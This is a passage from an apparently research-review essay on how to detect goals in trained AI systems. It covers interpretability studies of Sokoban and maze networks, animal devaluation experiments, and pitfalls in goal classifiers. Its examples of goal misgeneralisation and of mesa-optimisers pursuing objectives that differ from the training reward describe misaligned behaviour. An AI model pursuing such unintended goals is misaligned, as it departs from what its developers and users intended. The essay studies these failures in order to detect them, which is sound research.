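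The same study shows why decoding isn't enough. Its probe for the agent's own direction predicted later moves fairly well, scoring 72 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. But changing what that probe read altered the agent's move in the intended way only 7.1% of the time. From decoding alone, a researcher would have concluded that the network uses information that it mostly doesn't use in that form.

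### How the network builds its plan

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 of the network's channels without using probes. Each channel holds one number per square of the board, and they found 59 that record intended paths. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from one step to the next cut the network's success rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

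The researchers also worked out much of how the network builds a plan:

1. Boxes and targets start short stretches of path in the squares next to them.
2. The network's weights extend these stretches one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. Walls produce negative values. These spread back along a path that has hit a wall and erase it, so another path can grow instead.
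4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They found the same main structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

This is strong evidence that training can produce planning without anyone building it in. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimiser produced by training. They argue that its objective differs from the training reward. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so the reward favoured short routes. The network usually takes short routes, but only because a short path tends to connect first. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partial paths, one of 13 steps and one of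 7, each two squares short of the target. It took the longer one. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed this, because short paths normally connect first.

It is less clear that anyone has found the network's goal. The experiments changed the route to a target or the next move, but they never gave the network a different goal. The network chooses between routes by preferring whichever path connects first, while the aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the wiring that makes paths grow from both. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that the system represents explicitly, and people can reasonably disagree about whether this wiring qualifies. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

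### Moving the target

An experiment with mazes came closer to changing what a network aims for. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that an earlier project had trained on mazes with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location.

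They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. In 40% of 200 mazes, this changed the network's most likely move at the point where the routes divided. When the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. In some mazes, raising a single activation out of 32,768 sent the network past the real cheese to the spot corresponding to that activation.

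The edits gave only incomplete control. The network did not always go to the edited location, just as it did not always go to real cheese, and moving the real cheese redirected it more reliably than any edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese. They used distances in the maze to predict whether the network would go to the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They describe a network with several goals that depend on context, unlike PlaNet, which has a single reward component.

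### One goal, many mechanisms

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that systems with very different workings can have the same goal (multiple realisability). A probe that recognises cheese-seeking in one mouse may fail on another, and a single system may have several mechanisms that lead it to cheese, as the maze network apparently does.

To demonstrate the problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Both tasks involved sorting points into two classes that a straight boundary could separate, but the points in each task came from a different statistical distribution. A non-linear classifier failed as completely as a linear one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, although they concede that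 the failure may be due to the kind of classifier they used.

This concession matters more than they acknowledge. A network's weights determine its answer to every input. If the two tasks require different answers to some inputs, the weights must contain information about which task the network learned, and anyone could extract it by running the network on those inputs. If the tasks never require different answers, networks that have learned them need not differ in anything that deserves to be called a goal. Either way, the result shows that these classifiers failed to find a difference, not that none existed.

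Such a failure also has a familiar explanation. Reordering the hidden units between a network's input and output, along with their connections, does not change what the network does. Ten hidden units have 10!, or 3,628,800, possible orders. Separately trained networks can therefore behave identically despite having completely different lists of weights, and a simple classifier has little chance of learning that they are equivalent.

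This is a good reason not to expect a universal goal detector that takes any model's weights as input. It is much less of a problem for activations within one model, where a given unit keeps its place from one input to the next, so a researcher can watch how it responds as the cheese moves. All the successful maze and Sokoban experiments worked this way. Model size does not affect this argument, although a larger model may spread information over more units, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to do. Sorting points is also a poor stand-in for pursuing a goal, because the network gives one answer and has nothing to steer towards.

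The Sokoban results suggest that multiple realisability can be less of a problem in practice than in principle, since all five networks developed similar channels. But these networks had the same architecture and training task, and Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a different kind of network might learn a different algorithm.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is that a goal may depend partly on the environment. They imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in the maze, a researcher who decodes the mouse's target will label it "cheese", and nothing inside the mouse will show that the label is wrong. The researcher could find out by adding a yellow toy. The internal evidence is still useful, but the experimenter's choice of environments determines how precisely anyone can describe what a decoded feature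 stands for.

### Whether looking inside breaks the circle

Decoding alone can be as circular as scoring by test performance. If a researcher trains a probe to read the cheese's location from the turn agent, the probe will always be right in the original maze, because the answer is always "left". A plan decoder will also succeed, because the agent always makes the same moves. A researcher who took either result as evidence of a goal would find one in any agent that reliably solved the maze.

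Varying the cheese's position while training the probe deals with the first mistake. Ruling out the second requires an intervention, because a stored response predicts later moves just as well as a plan does. Even with an intervention, the researcher relies on behaviour. Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent later did there, and checked the labels by seeing whether the agent changed its route. Without some such link to behaviour, a researcher could not tell from a channel's grid of numbers that it represents "box right" or "cheese".

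This reliance on behaviour need not be circular, as long as training did not select for that behaviour. Training never rewarded the Sokoban network for taking the long route after someone added a vector to its activations, so successful training did not guarantee that result. Such experiments can also fail in a network that performs well, as patching single layers of GPT-OSS-20B did.

These studies can't establish how often training produces planners. The researchers picked the Sokoban network because it already behaved like one. For example, it did better when it had extra time to compute. One clear case is enough to prove that training can produce planning, but to estimate how often it does, researchers would have to apply the same methods to networks not picked for planner-like behavior, including some that score well with stored responses.

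They would also need a test that an agent with only stored responses can't pass. Changing the agent's next move is too easy, since editing the turn agent's stored "left" to "right" will make it turn right. A more demanding test is to change where the agent represents the target. If a researcher edits the map agent's record to put the cheese in the right arm, the agent should turn right when it comes up the stem and go straight across when it starts from the left arm. The edited turn agent will turn right wherever it starts.

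## Whether performance and goal pursuit come apart

A system might score well on a test without pursuing the outcome that the test rewards, or pursue that outcome and still score badly, so test scores could be a misleading measure of its goals. Psychologists who studied rats faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. They devised an experiment to tell whether an animal that is good at getting food is actually working for the food.

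### Making the food worthless

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to want the food. It may instead have formed a habit, a response that the situation triggers regardless of what follows. An experimenter can find out by outcome devaluation, which means making the food worthless to the rat and then checking whether the rat still works for it. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981:

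1. Training: hungry rats pressed a lever to get one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain. The other kind arrived for free, whatever the rat did.
2. Devaluation: the experimenters took the lever away. They repeatedly let each rat eat one kind of pellet and then made it ill, until it refused to eat that kind. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one.
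3. Test: the experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

Rats that had lost their taste for the pellets they earned by pressing a lever pressed it less than rats that had lost their taste for the free pellets. Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a food, so neither fact alone explains the difference. The rats must have learned which pellet the lever produced, and their pressing depended on still wanting it. Later experimenters found the same effect in monkeys and people.

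The test must take place without reward, a procedure called extinction. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat pressing purely out of habit would get a disgusting pellet and soon learn to press less, making it look like a rat that had cared about the outcome all along. Without pellets, any difference between the groups must come from what they learned earlier.

*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) shows that a rewarded test can hide a difference between two actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half of them received a nausea-inducing injection straight after drinking the solution, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without reward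 the next day, the rats that had been put off the sugar performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. When the sugar solution was available again, they soon cut back on both actions. A rewarded test alone would have suggested that both actions depended on the value of the sugar from the start.

### Equal rewards, different control

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a food they no longer want, but after extensive training they often keep pressing for pellets they would refuse to eat (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). In a common set-up, this change takes about 360 pairings of a lever press with a pellet (Bouton, 2021, *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*). The rats keep earning pellets during the extra training, so an experimenter who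 only counted pellets would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

The amount of training does not by itself determine whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual. In Bouton's laboratory, rats whose lever presses produced food only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 pairings of a press with a pellet. Only about half of the tones had included a pellet. When Bouton and colleagues made every tone include at least one pellet but kept the number of pairings equal, the rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

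The rule that links presses to pellets matters too. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, Perez and Dickinson give these formulas:

ratio schedule: Y = nB

interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

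Here n is the chance that a press produces a pellet, t is the average wait in minutes, and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. Suppose n is 0.1 and t and a are both 1. Doubling the rate from 10 to 20 presses per minute doubles the ratio rat's food from 1 to 2 pellets per minute. The interval rat's food rises only from 0.91 to 0.95 pellets per minute, so it has little opportunity to notice that pressing more brings more food. Perez and Dickinson argue that this weak correlation produces habits.

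The first attempts to show a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats all used interval schedules, and all failed. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules directly, once with the chance of a pellet per press matched between groups and once with the number of pellets per minute matched. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained rats. The groups therefore differed in whether they were working for the food even when they got pellets at the same rate, and scoring the rats by pellets obtained would have made the groups look equally goal-directed.

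However, interval training does not always produce habits. Rats that learned to choose between two levers with different rewards remained goal-directed on interval schedules. More generally, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training.

Extra training has been especially unreliable at producing habits in people. An earlier study of 31 people found that three days of training made them less sensitive to devaluation than one day did, but de Wit and colleagues failed to produce such an effect in five experiments. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, some with 6 practice trials and others with 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and counted how often the students still pressed the pedal for that side.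 Longer training did not make their responses more habitual. In one of the five experiments, the results were about four times as likely if extra training had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of 3.96). Ninety-nine trials are few compared with the repetitions behind an everyday habit, but these failures give good reason not to assume that AI systems will follow the pattern found in rats.

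### Learning with and without a model

A distinction from reinforcement learning may explain the difference. A model-based learner stores which state each action leads to and how good each state is, and works out the best action when it has to choose. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action, built up from past rewards, and takes the action with the highest value. The Q-tables that Xu and Rivera trained on the *Taxi* game are model-free.

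*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the rat experiment in these terms. The simulated rat earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. The food later becomes poisonous, with a reward of −1. If we ignore discounting, both kinds of learner initially value a lever press at 1. Once the rat has learned about the poison without using the lever, a model-based learner can trace the consequences of a press (lever, tray, food) and revalue it at −1, but a model-free learner keeps the stored value of 1 because it has not pressed the lever since the food changed.

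Psychologists disagree about how well this distinction matches the one between goals and habits. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes some recent accounts in which habits grow through repetition alone rather than through stored reward values. The paper also notes that a single action may come from both kinds of control at once.

The same test can separate the two agents in the T-shaped maze. Suppose the map agent's map records both where the cheese is and what it is worth, and the agent heads for the most valuable place. Both agents reach the cheese on all 100 runs. The experimenter then lets each agent discover, outside the maze, that cheese is now worth −1, and returns it to the foot of the stem with further learning switched off. The map agent avoids the left arm, while the turn agent still goes left. If the experimenter continues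 to score the agents on reaching the left arm, the turn agent scores 100% and the map agent scores 0%. This ranking is wrong, because only the map agent responded to the change.

An agent can pass this test without planning. One way is to use the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. For each action, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each place afterwards, and it stores the value of each place separately. In the maze, it would store that turning left leads to the left arm and turning right leads to the right arm. If the cheese in the left arm is worth 1, turning left is worth one expected visit times 1, which is 1. If the value of the cheese changes to −1, the value of turning left immediately becomes −1 too, without the agent imagining any sequence of steps.

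Changing the layout reveals the difference between the agents. Suppose the experimenter swaps the far ends of the two passages, so that the left passage now leads to the right arm. The agents learn this by starting inside the passages, without going through the junction. A planner can combine the new fact with what it knows about the junction. The agent with stored predictions has not turned at the junction since the swap, so its predictions for the turns remain out of date.

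| Agent | Usual maze | Cheese made worthless | Passages swapped, cheese still good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn agent, or stored action values | Goes left | Goes left | Goes left |
| Stored predictions of places | Goes left | Avoids the left | Goes left |
| Planner with a map | Goes left | Avoids the left | Goes right |

Whether the agent with stored predictions has a goal depends on the definition. It acts to get the cheese only while the cheese is worth having, which is enough to have a goal under the behavioural views. It would not count as an optimiser under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it does no search.

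### If actions had different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The ice is slippery, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

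pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose that the cheese moves, so that q falls to 0.1. The two chances change places, and a mouse that knows about the move and wants the cheese should now choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays put but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25. A mouse that always goes right would have the same 70% success rate before the change but would not adapt to it.

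This definition addresses a weakness in Orseau and colleagues' approach, which tests whether a goal gives a shorter description of behaviour. The description of a single choice between left and right is already so short that no goal can shorten it. A record of past behaviour also doesn't show whether success was an accident, as it was for the rock. Intervening on the consequences can show this, even for a single choice.

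However, the definition depends on how the system learns of the change. Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse could find out through repeated trials. An ordinary thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, where a finished policy generally doesn't count as an agent because it doesn't change when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process that produced it does count.

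The training hypothesis depends on this distinction. If a researcher changes the maze, retrains the turn agent and finds that it now goes right, the training process has adapted. Crediting the finished policy with a goal on this basis would be circular again, because almost any successfully trained system would pass. The rat experiments avoid this mistake by testing without reward. The equivalent for AI is to switch off training, so that the system receives information about the change only through its inputs. Language models are well suited to this test because they can read about a change without their weights being updated.

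Changing the consequences is also more practical for AI than changing the value of an outcome. An experimenter can put a rat off its food through its sense of taste, but a trained policy usually doesn't receive the reward during a test, so rewriting the reward function doesn't change what it does. If the system has goals, the experimenter would have to know what they are to make an outcome worthless to it, but could move the cheese without knowing them.

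### The right skills and the wrong target

The best-known AI example comes from *CoinRun*, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a trained system remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. The failure became much rarer when they moved the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels.

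The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, which sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese, came from the same project.

In both games, a high training score was compatible with several targets, because the coin had always been near the end of the level and the cheese had always been near the corner. The score was therefore misleading evidence that the agents had the goal the designers intended. The agents may still have had goals. Moving the coin rules out only the coin as the *CoinRun* agent's sole target. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have learned a set of responses, such as running right and jumping over obstacles. An experimenter could test between these explanations by putting the end of the level on the left or blocking the usual route.

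Language models can make similar mistakes. Also in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave the language model Gopher examples of a conversation in which an assistant asks for the values of the unknowns in an arithmetic expression and then works out the answer. Every example had two unknowns. When given an expression with none, Gopher still asked a pointless question before answering. The examples fitted both "work out the answer" and "ask questions first, then answer". As with the coin, no one could tell from the score on problems like the examples which rule the model was following.

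### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues ran several tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated text grids. They first took 300 grids, of five sizes and six wall densities, and reflected them, rotated them by 90 degrees, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes should make no difference, since each keeps the shortest path the same length. None had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, and Arghal and colleagues conclude that its behaviour depends on the task rather than on incidental features of particular grids.

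The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to. If the program that generates the grids doesn't favor any direction, it could also have produced the reflected grids. An agent that could only reach goals on its left would solve about half of the original grids. After reflection it would solve the other half, so its average would not change. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which detects a consistent rise or fall in scores and would miss this limitation. The original scores are better evidence. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal, which a stored route could not achieve on random layouts.

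The other tests added a key. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch the key to open it. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, which resembles outcome devaluation because the key had no other use. The model mostly stopped fetching the key, picking it up in 17% of runs.

The useless key still had some influence. Although 97.2% of all moves were optimal, 75% of the rest went towards the key. The key therefore accounts for at most about two moves in every hundred, and some of those would have gone towards it by chance. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the key's influence can't be detected from the success rate alone.

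In a third test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, more than the 50% expected from an even choice, although it may have favoured that side anyway. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each, that gap could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Alternatively, the model may have taken the key's presence as a hint, since the prompt explained what keys and doors were, and a careful reader might suspect that a key mentioned in the instructions would be needed. A prompt stating plainly that the key had no use would help to separate the two explanations.

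The same experiments illustrate the opposite error, in which a model scores low even though it has the goal. Every move was optimal in completely open grids, but only 66.6% were optimal in the most maze-like ones, even though the instruction to reach the goal was the same. If accuracy measured goal-directedness, the model would be less goal-directed in grids with more walls. It is much more likely that mazes are harder. Comparing results with the model's ability, or with its beliefs about the grid, is meant to correct for this.

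### Devaluation for language models

A full devaluation test would train a language-model agent to work for an outcome, then make the outcome worthless and test the agent without reward. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses how such a test might run, but there do not seem to be any published results. The closest experiments measure persistence. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) examined how readily models give up one goal for another, running each model 40 times. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as persistent as people, GPT-5 was more persistent, and most models differed from the human average. High persistence doesn't distinguish an agent devoted to its goal from one acting out of habit, because both will carry on.

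Language models have a great advantage as experimental subjects because researchers can compare a model with an identical copy that did not have the same experience. They can compare a rat that has lost its appetite only with other rats. Schulz and Scheuber base their standard for judging what caused a change in a machine on this comparison between copies.

The main difficulty is that a model may produce the expected response by extrapolating from its training text. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. The problem is just as serious for devaluation tests, because many stories and textbooks describe people who stop wanting food that has made them ill. If the experimenter tells a model that the cheese is now poisonous and the model avoids it, the model may be continuing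 a familiar kind of story or following an implied instruction.

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish changes that a model reads about from changes that follow from its own actions. The difference can matter even when the immediate response looks the same. In an experiment they cite, people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching someone else receive them, or by being told about them. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, those who had only been told about the shocks did not react.

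A devaluation test for a language-model agent could therefore let the agent experience the loss of value instead of announcing it. Suppose an agent earns red credits with one tool and blue credits with another, and can spend both on things it needs for its task. One copy then discovers, by trying to spend them, that red credits no longer buy anything. A second copy discovers the same about blue credits. The experimenter gives both copies access to the tools again, but pays out no credits and doesn't mention the change. If the first copy uses the red tool less than the second does, the agent knows what the tool was for and takes into account whether it is still worth using. As in the rat experiment, the second copy controls for the general effect of disappointment.

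Even this result would show only that the agent worked for credits as a means to its task, which would still come from the prompt. The result would also be much weaker evidence if training had included many similar changes, since the agent could have learned a stored response to worthless credits.

### Reading a null result

A subject may keep working for a devalued outcome for reasons other than habit. Rats can do so because they have not yet discovered that the food is now unpleasant. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats drank sugar solution once and then became ill. Only those that tasted it again before the test pressed the lever less. The others may still have been working for a drink they remembered as pleasant, rather than acting out of habit. Robert Rescorla later found a devaluation effect without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues attribute the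 discrepancy to how close the action was to the reward. In their own second experiment, a further taste reduced the first action in the sequence but not the last.

Subjects can also fail because they never learned which action produced which outcome. De Wit and colleagues checked for this by asking participants afterwards which signal had predicted a shock to which wrist, and how sure they were that the disconnected side was safe. A researcher could ask a language model similar questions after the test. A model that answers correctly that the red credits are worthless, but kept earning them, is more likely to be acting from habit than one that answers incorrectly.

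Even when the subject has full knowledge, persistence doesn't necessarily mean that a habit is strong. De Wit and colleagues point out that it can also result from weak goal-directed control. The subject may also be pursuing a different goal, as when a *CoinRun* agent heads for the end of the level. Schulz and Scheuber give the example of chatbots that kept betting on a losing slot machine, which some researchers described as addiction. The instructions may have hinted at hidden patterns, in which case continuing to bet was a reasonable way to look for them.

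A small or insensitive experiment can also miss a real effect. For all these reasons, a devaluation test should include a case where the subject should change its behaviour if the procedure works, such as offering the rat the food directly. If the rat refuses the pellet but keeps pressing for it, the devaluation has clearly worked. Without such a check, goal-directed subjects may fail nearly as often as habitual ones. A failure is then weak evidence under Bayes' rule, as is a pass on a test that almost everything passes.

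Even in a well-controlled test, a failure is evidence only about behaviour under the conditions of that test. Bouton found that habits depend heavily on context, and that moving a rat to a new place or giving it an unexpected reward could make its behaviour goal-directed again. If AI systems were similar, a model that acted out of habit in a familiar test could start to pursue the outcome in an unfamiliar one.

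## Whether a classifier can be built without assuming its answer

Devaluation tests are slow, and the experimenter has to know what a system wants in order to make that thing worthless. A classifier that recognised goal-directed systems from their actions or activations would be much more convenient. But classifiers learn from labelled examples, and nobody has a large collection of systems known to have or lack goals. Xu and Rivera instead used training labels, which record how the researchers produced each system.

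### The circle in training labels

Suppose a researcher labels sparsely trained models "goal-directed" and densely trained models "not goal-directed", then trains a classifier that correctly labels 95% of new models, even those trained on new data. Sparse training evidently leaves a recognisable trace, but only the researcher's choice of label connects that trace to goals. Similarly, a program that could tell essays from two schools apart, including essays by new pupils, would not become a test of creativity if someone called one of them "the creative school".

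If a model's rating carries no information about goals beyond what it reveals about training, then

P(goal | rating) = P(goal | sparse) P(sparse | rating) + P(goal | dense) P(dense | rating)

The classifier estimates only the probability that a model's training was sparse rather than dense. Suppose it is 95% confident that a model had sparse training. If 80% of sparsely trained models and 10% of densely trained models have goals, the chance that this model has one is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 77%. If only 10% of either kind have goals, the chance is 10%. To choose between these figures, the researcher has to know how often sparse training produces goals, which is the question they built the classifier to answer. A classifier that generalises better identifies the type of training more reliably, but it still doesn't show how often that training produces goals.

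Xu and Rivera considered a different refinement. Random policies may be so easy to recognise that the classifier's ratings cluster near 0 and 1, so they suggested going from UPS to USS in smaller steps:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)]

If a policy is 3 times as likely under USS as under URS, and 4 times as likely under URS as under UPS, it is 12 times as likely under USS as under UPS. Smaller steps should make the estimates more stable. But when trained policies replace optimal ones, every step still compares ways of producing policies, so the method remains circular.

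### Training leaves many traces

The problem is more serious because goals are not the main thing that training leaves behind. In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image-recognition networks with randomly chosen settings, then trained other networks to read those settings from the weights. These other networks could identify the set of training images, the algorithm that adjusted the weights and the method of choosing the starting weights with fairly high accuracy. Some of this information could be read from 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of an average network.

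Eilertsen and colleagues excluded networks that had failed to learn, so their classifiers had to do more than separate successful training from failed training. But the method of choosing the starting weights, one of the easiest settings to detect, was also the setting most closely related to test accuracy. Evidence about how a network was trained can therefore also be evidence about how well it performs. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifier identified which of five sources a network's training data came from 99% to 100% of the time, and which of 100 sources 46% of the time.

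Language models carry similar traces. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, used LoRA to make 36 versions of one small model. LoRA trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and Xu and Rivera also used it to fine-tune their Llama models. Rane's classifiers predicted whether a version had been trained on medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or stories. They were right 42% of the time from statistics of the weights, 61% from activations and 64% from the model's outputs, compared with 20% for guessing. The prompts were deliberately neutral, such as a request to describe a morning routine.

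Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, also seem to change models differently. According to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of a model's parameters unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. A program given a model's weights from before and after training could tell these models apart just by counting unchanged parameters.

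Researchers disagree about some of the other differences. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning preserves the singular values of a model's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, while supervised fine-tuning distorts them. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found almost no change in the singular values after either kind of training. Even if this difference isn't real, a goal classifier could still learn a shortcut, because it needs only one readable difference.

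### Matching on performance

Test performance is the shortcut that Xu and Rivera warned about. Suppose a researcher has 100 policies from each of two classes, and 90 of the first class and 20 of the second pass the test. A classifier given only the pass or fail results can assign every policy that passes to the first class and the rest to the second. It will correctly classify 90 policies in the first class and 80 in the second, for an accuracy of 85%.

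The researcher can remove this advantage by choosing a set in which both classes pass equally often. If the classes must also be the same size, the largest such set has 30 policies from each.

| | First class | Second class | Accuracy from pass or fail alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 90 pass, 10 fail | 20 pass, 80 fail | 170 of 200, or 85% |
| Matched policies | 20 pass, 10 fail | 20 pass, 10 fail | 30 of 60, or 50% |

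A classifier that still does well on the matched set must be using something other than the test result. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 85% to 50% on that set, it was probably measuring test performance.

Besides discarding 140 policies, matching can remove the difference in goals between the classes along with the difference in scores. Suppose goals cause success, so that every policy that passes has a goal and every policy that fails lacks one. Each class in the matched set then contains 20 policies with goals and 10 without. A perfect goal detector would score 50% at telling the classes apart, the same as the pass-or-fail classifier. In this case, matching controls for what statisticians call a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect.

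A good result on the matched set is therefore more informative than a bad one. Researchers should report accuracy with and without matching, and if matching lowers accuracy, they should look for goals in some other way. They should also try to include more policies that succeed without goals, such as turn agents that always reach the cheese, because these separate the two explanations most clearly.

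Classes can also differ in how much training they received, which is why Xu and Rivera added policies from tree search. A more direct remedy is to save each policy at several stages of training, as Eilertsen and colleagues did with 20 snapshots per network, and compare policies at similar stages. Two models with equal numbers of updates may still have changed by very different amounts, for instance if one had a sparse loss and the other a dense one. The researcher can therefore match policies on the number of updates in one comparison and on the size of the change in another.

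Matching models on performance doesn't remove the traces of the training method either. In one comparison, *The Path Not Taken* used models that performed equally well at mathematics after reinforcement learning and after supervised fine-tuning, and the training method could still be identified from their weights.

### Separating the method from the outcome

Researchers can stop a classifier from relying on the training method by including equal numbers of successes and failures from each method. Suppose they train 100 maze policies by reinforcement learning and 100 by imitating recorded runs, then test whether each policy can find cheese in an unfamiliar place. If 80 of the first group and 20 of the second succeed, a classifier that recognises only the training method can predict the result with 80% accuracy. If they select 20 successes and 20 failures from each group, the same classifier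 is only 50% accurate.

This approach, called crossing, requires each method to produce both outcomes. If every policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeds and every imitator fails, no statistical adjustment can separate the method from the outcome, and the researchers need other methods. Intermediate methods may help. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a series of training settings between the two to find where the differences in weights arise. A researcher studying goal-directedness could use such a series to test whether ratings change with behavioural test results or with some detail of the training algorithm.

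A classifier may still memorise the particular methods in its training set. Researchers can detect this by holding out whole methods. With ten training methods, for example, they train the classifier on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until each method has been held out once.

Rane's results show why holding out individual models isn't enough. When the classifiers had already seen another model trained on the same dataset, they correctly named the dataset at least 94% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. For datasets they had never seen, they correctly named the broader domain only 42% to 64% of the time. A researcher who tested only on new models from familiar datasets might have thought the classifiers could identify domains almost perfectly.

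Holding out methods also changes how much evidence a researcher can claim. Rane trained two models on each of 18 datasets. Treating the 36 predictions as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 25% to 58% for the accuracy of the weight statistics, which excludes the accuracy expected from guessing. Accounting for the shared datasets widened the interval to 19% to 64%, which includes it. Likewise, a thousand policies from each of ten training methods provide an amount of evidence closer to ten independent observations than to ten thousand.

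However, a classifier can pass a test on held-out training methods by recognising something all the methods have in common. If sparse training always changes a model less than dense training does, a classifier that measures how much training changed the model will generalise to every new kind of sparse training. Holding out methods can reveal that a classifier has memorised details of particular methods, but the researcher still needs labels that could show a sparsely trained model to be goalless.

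### Controls that a good classifier should fail to recognise

A negative control is a case that should get a low rating. The simplest is a lookup table, which a researcher can build for a small world by recording what a planner does in each state. If goal-directedness requires internal planning, even a complete table should get a low rating. Under a behavioural definition, a complete table should get the same rating as the planner, so the researcher should instead use a table that covers only the training states and responds at random elsewhere.

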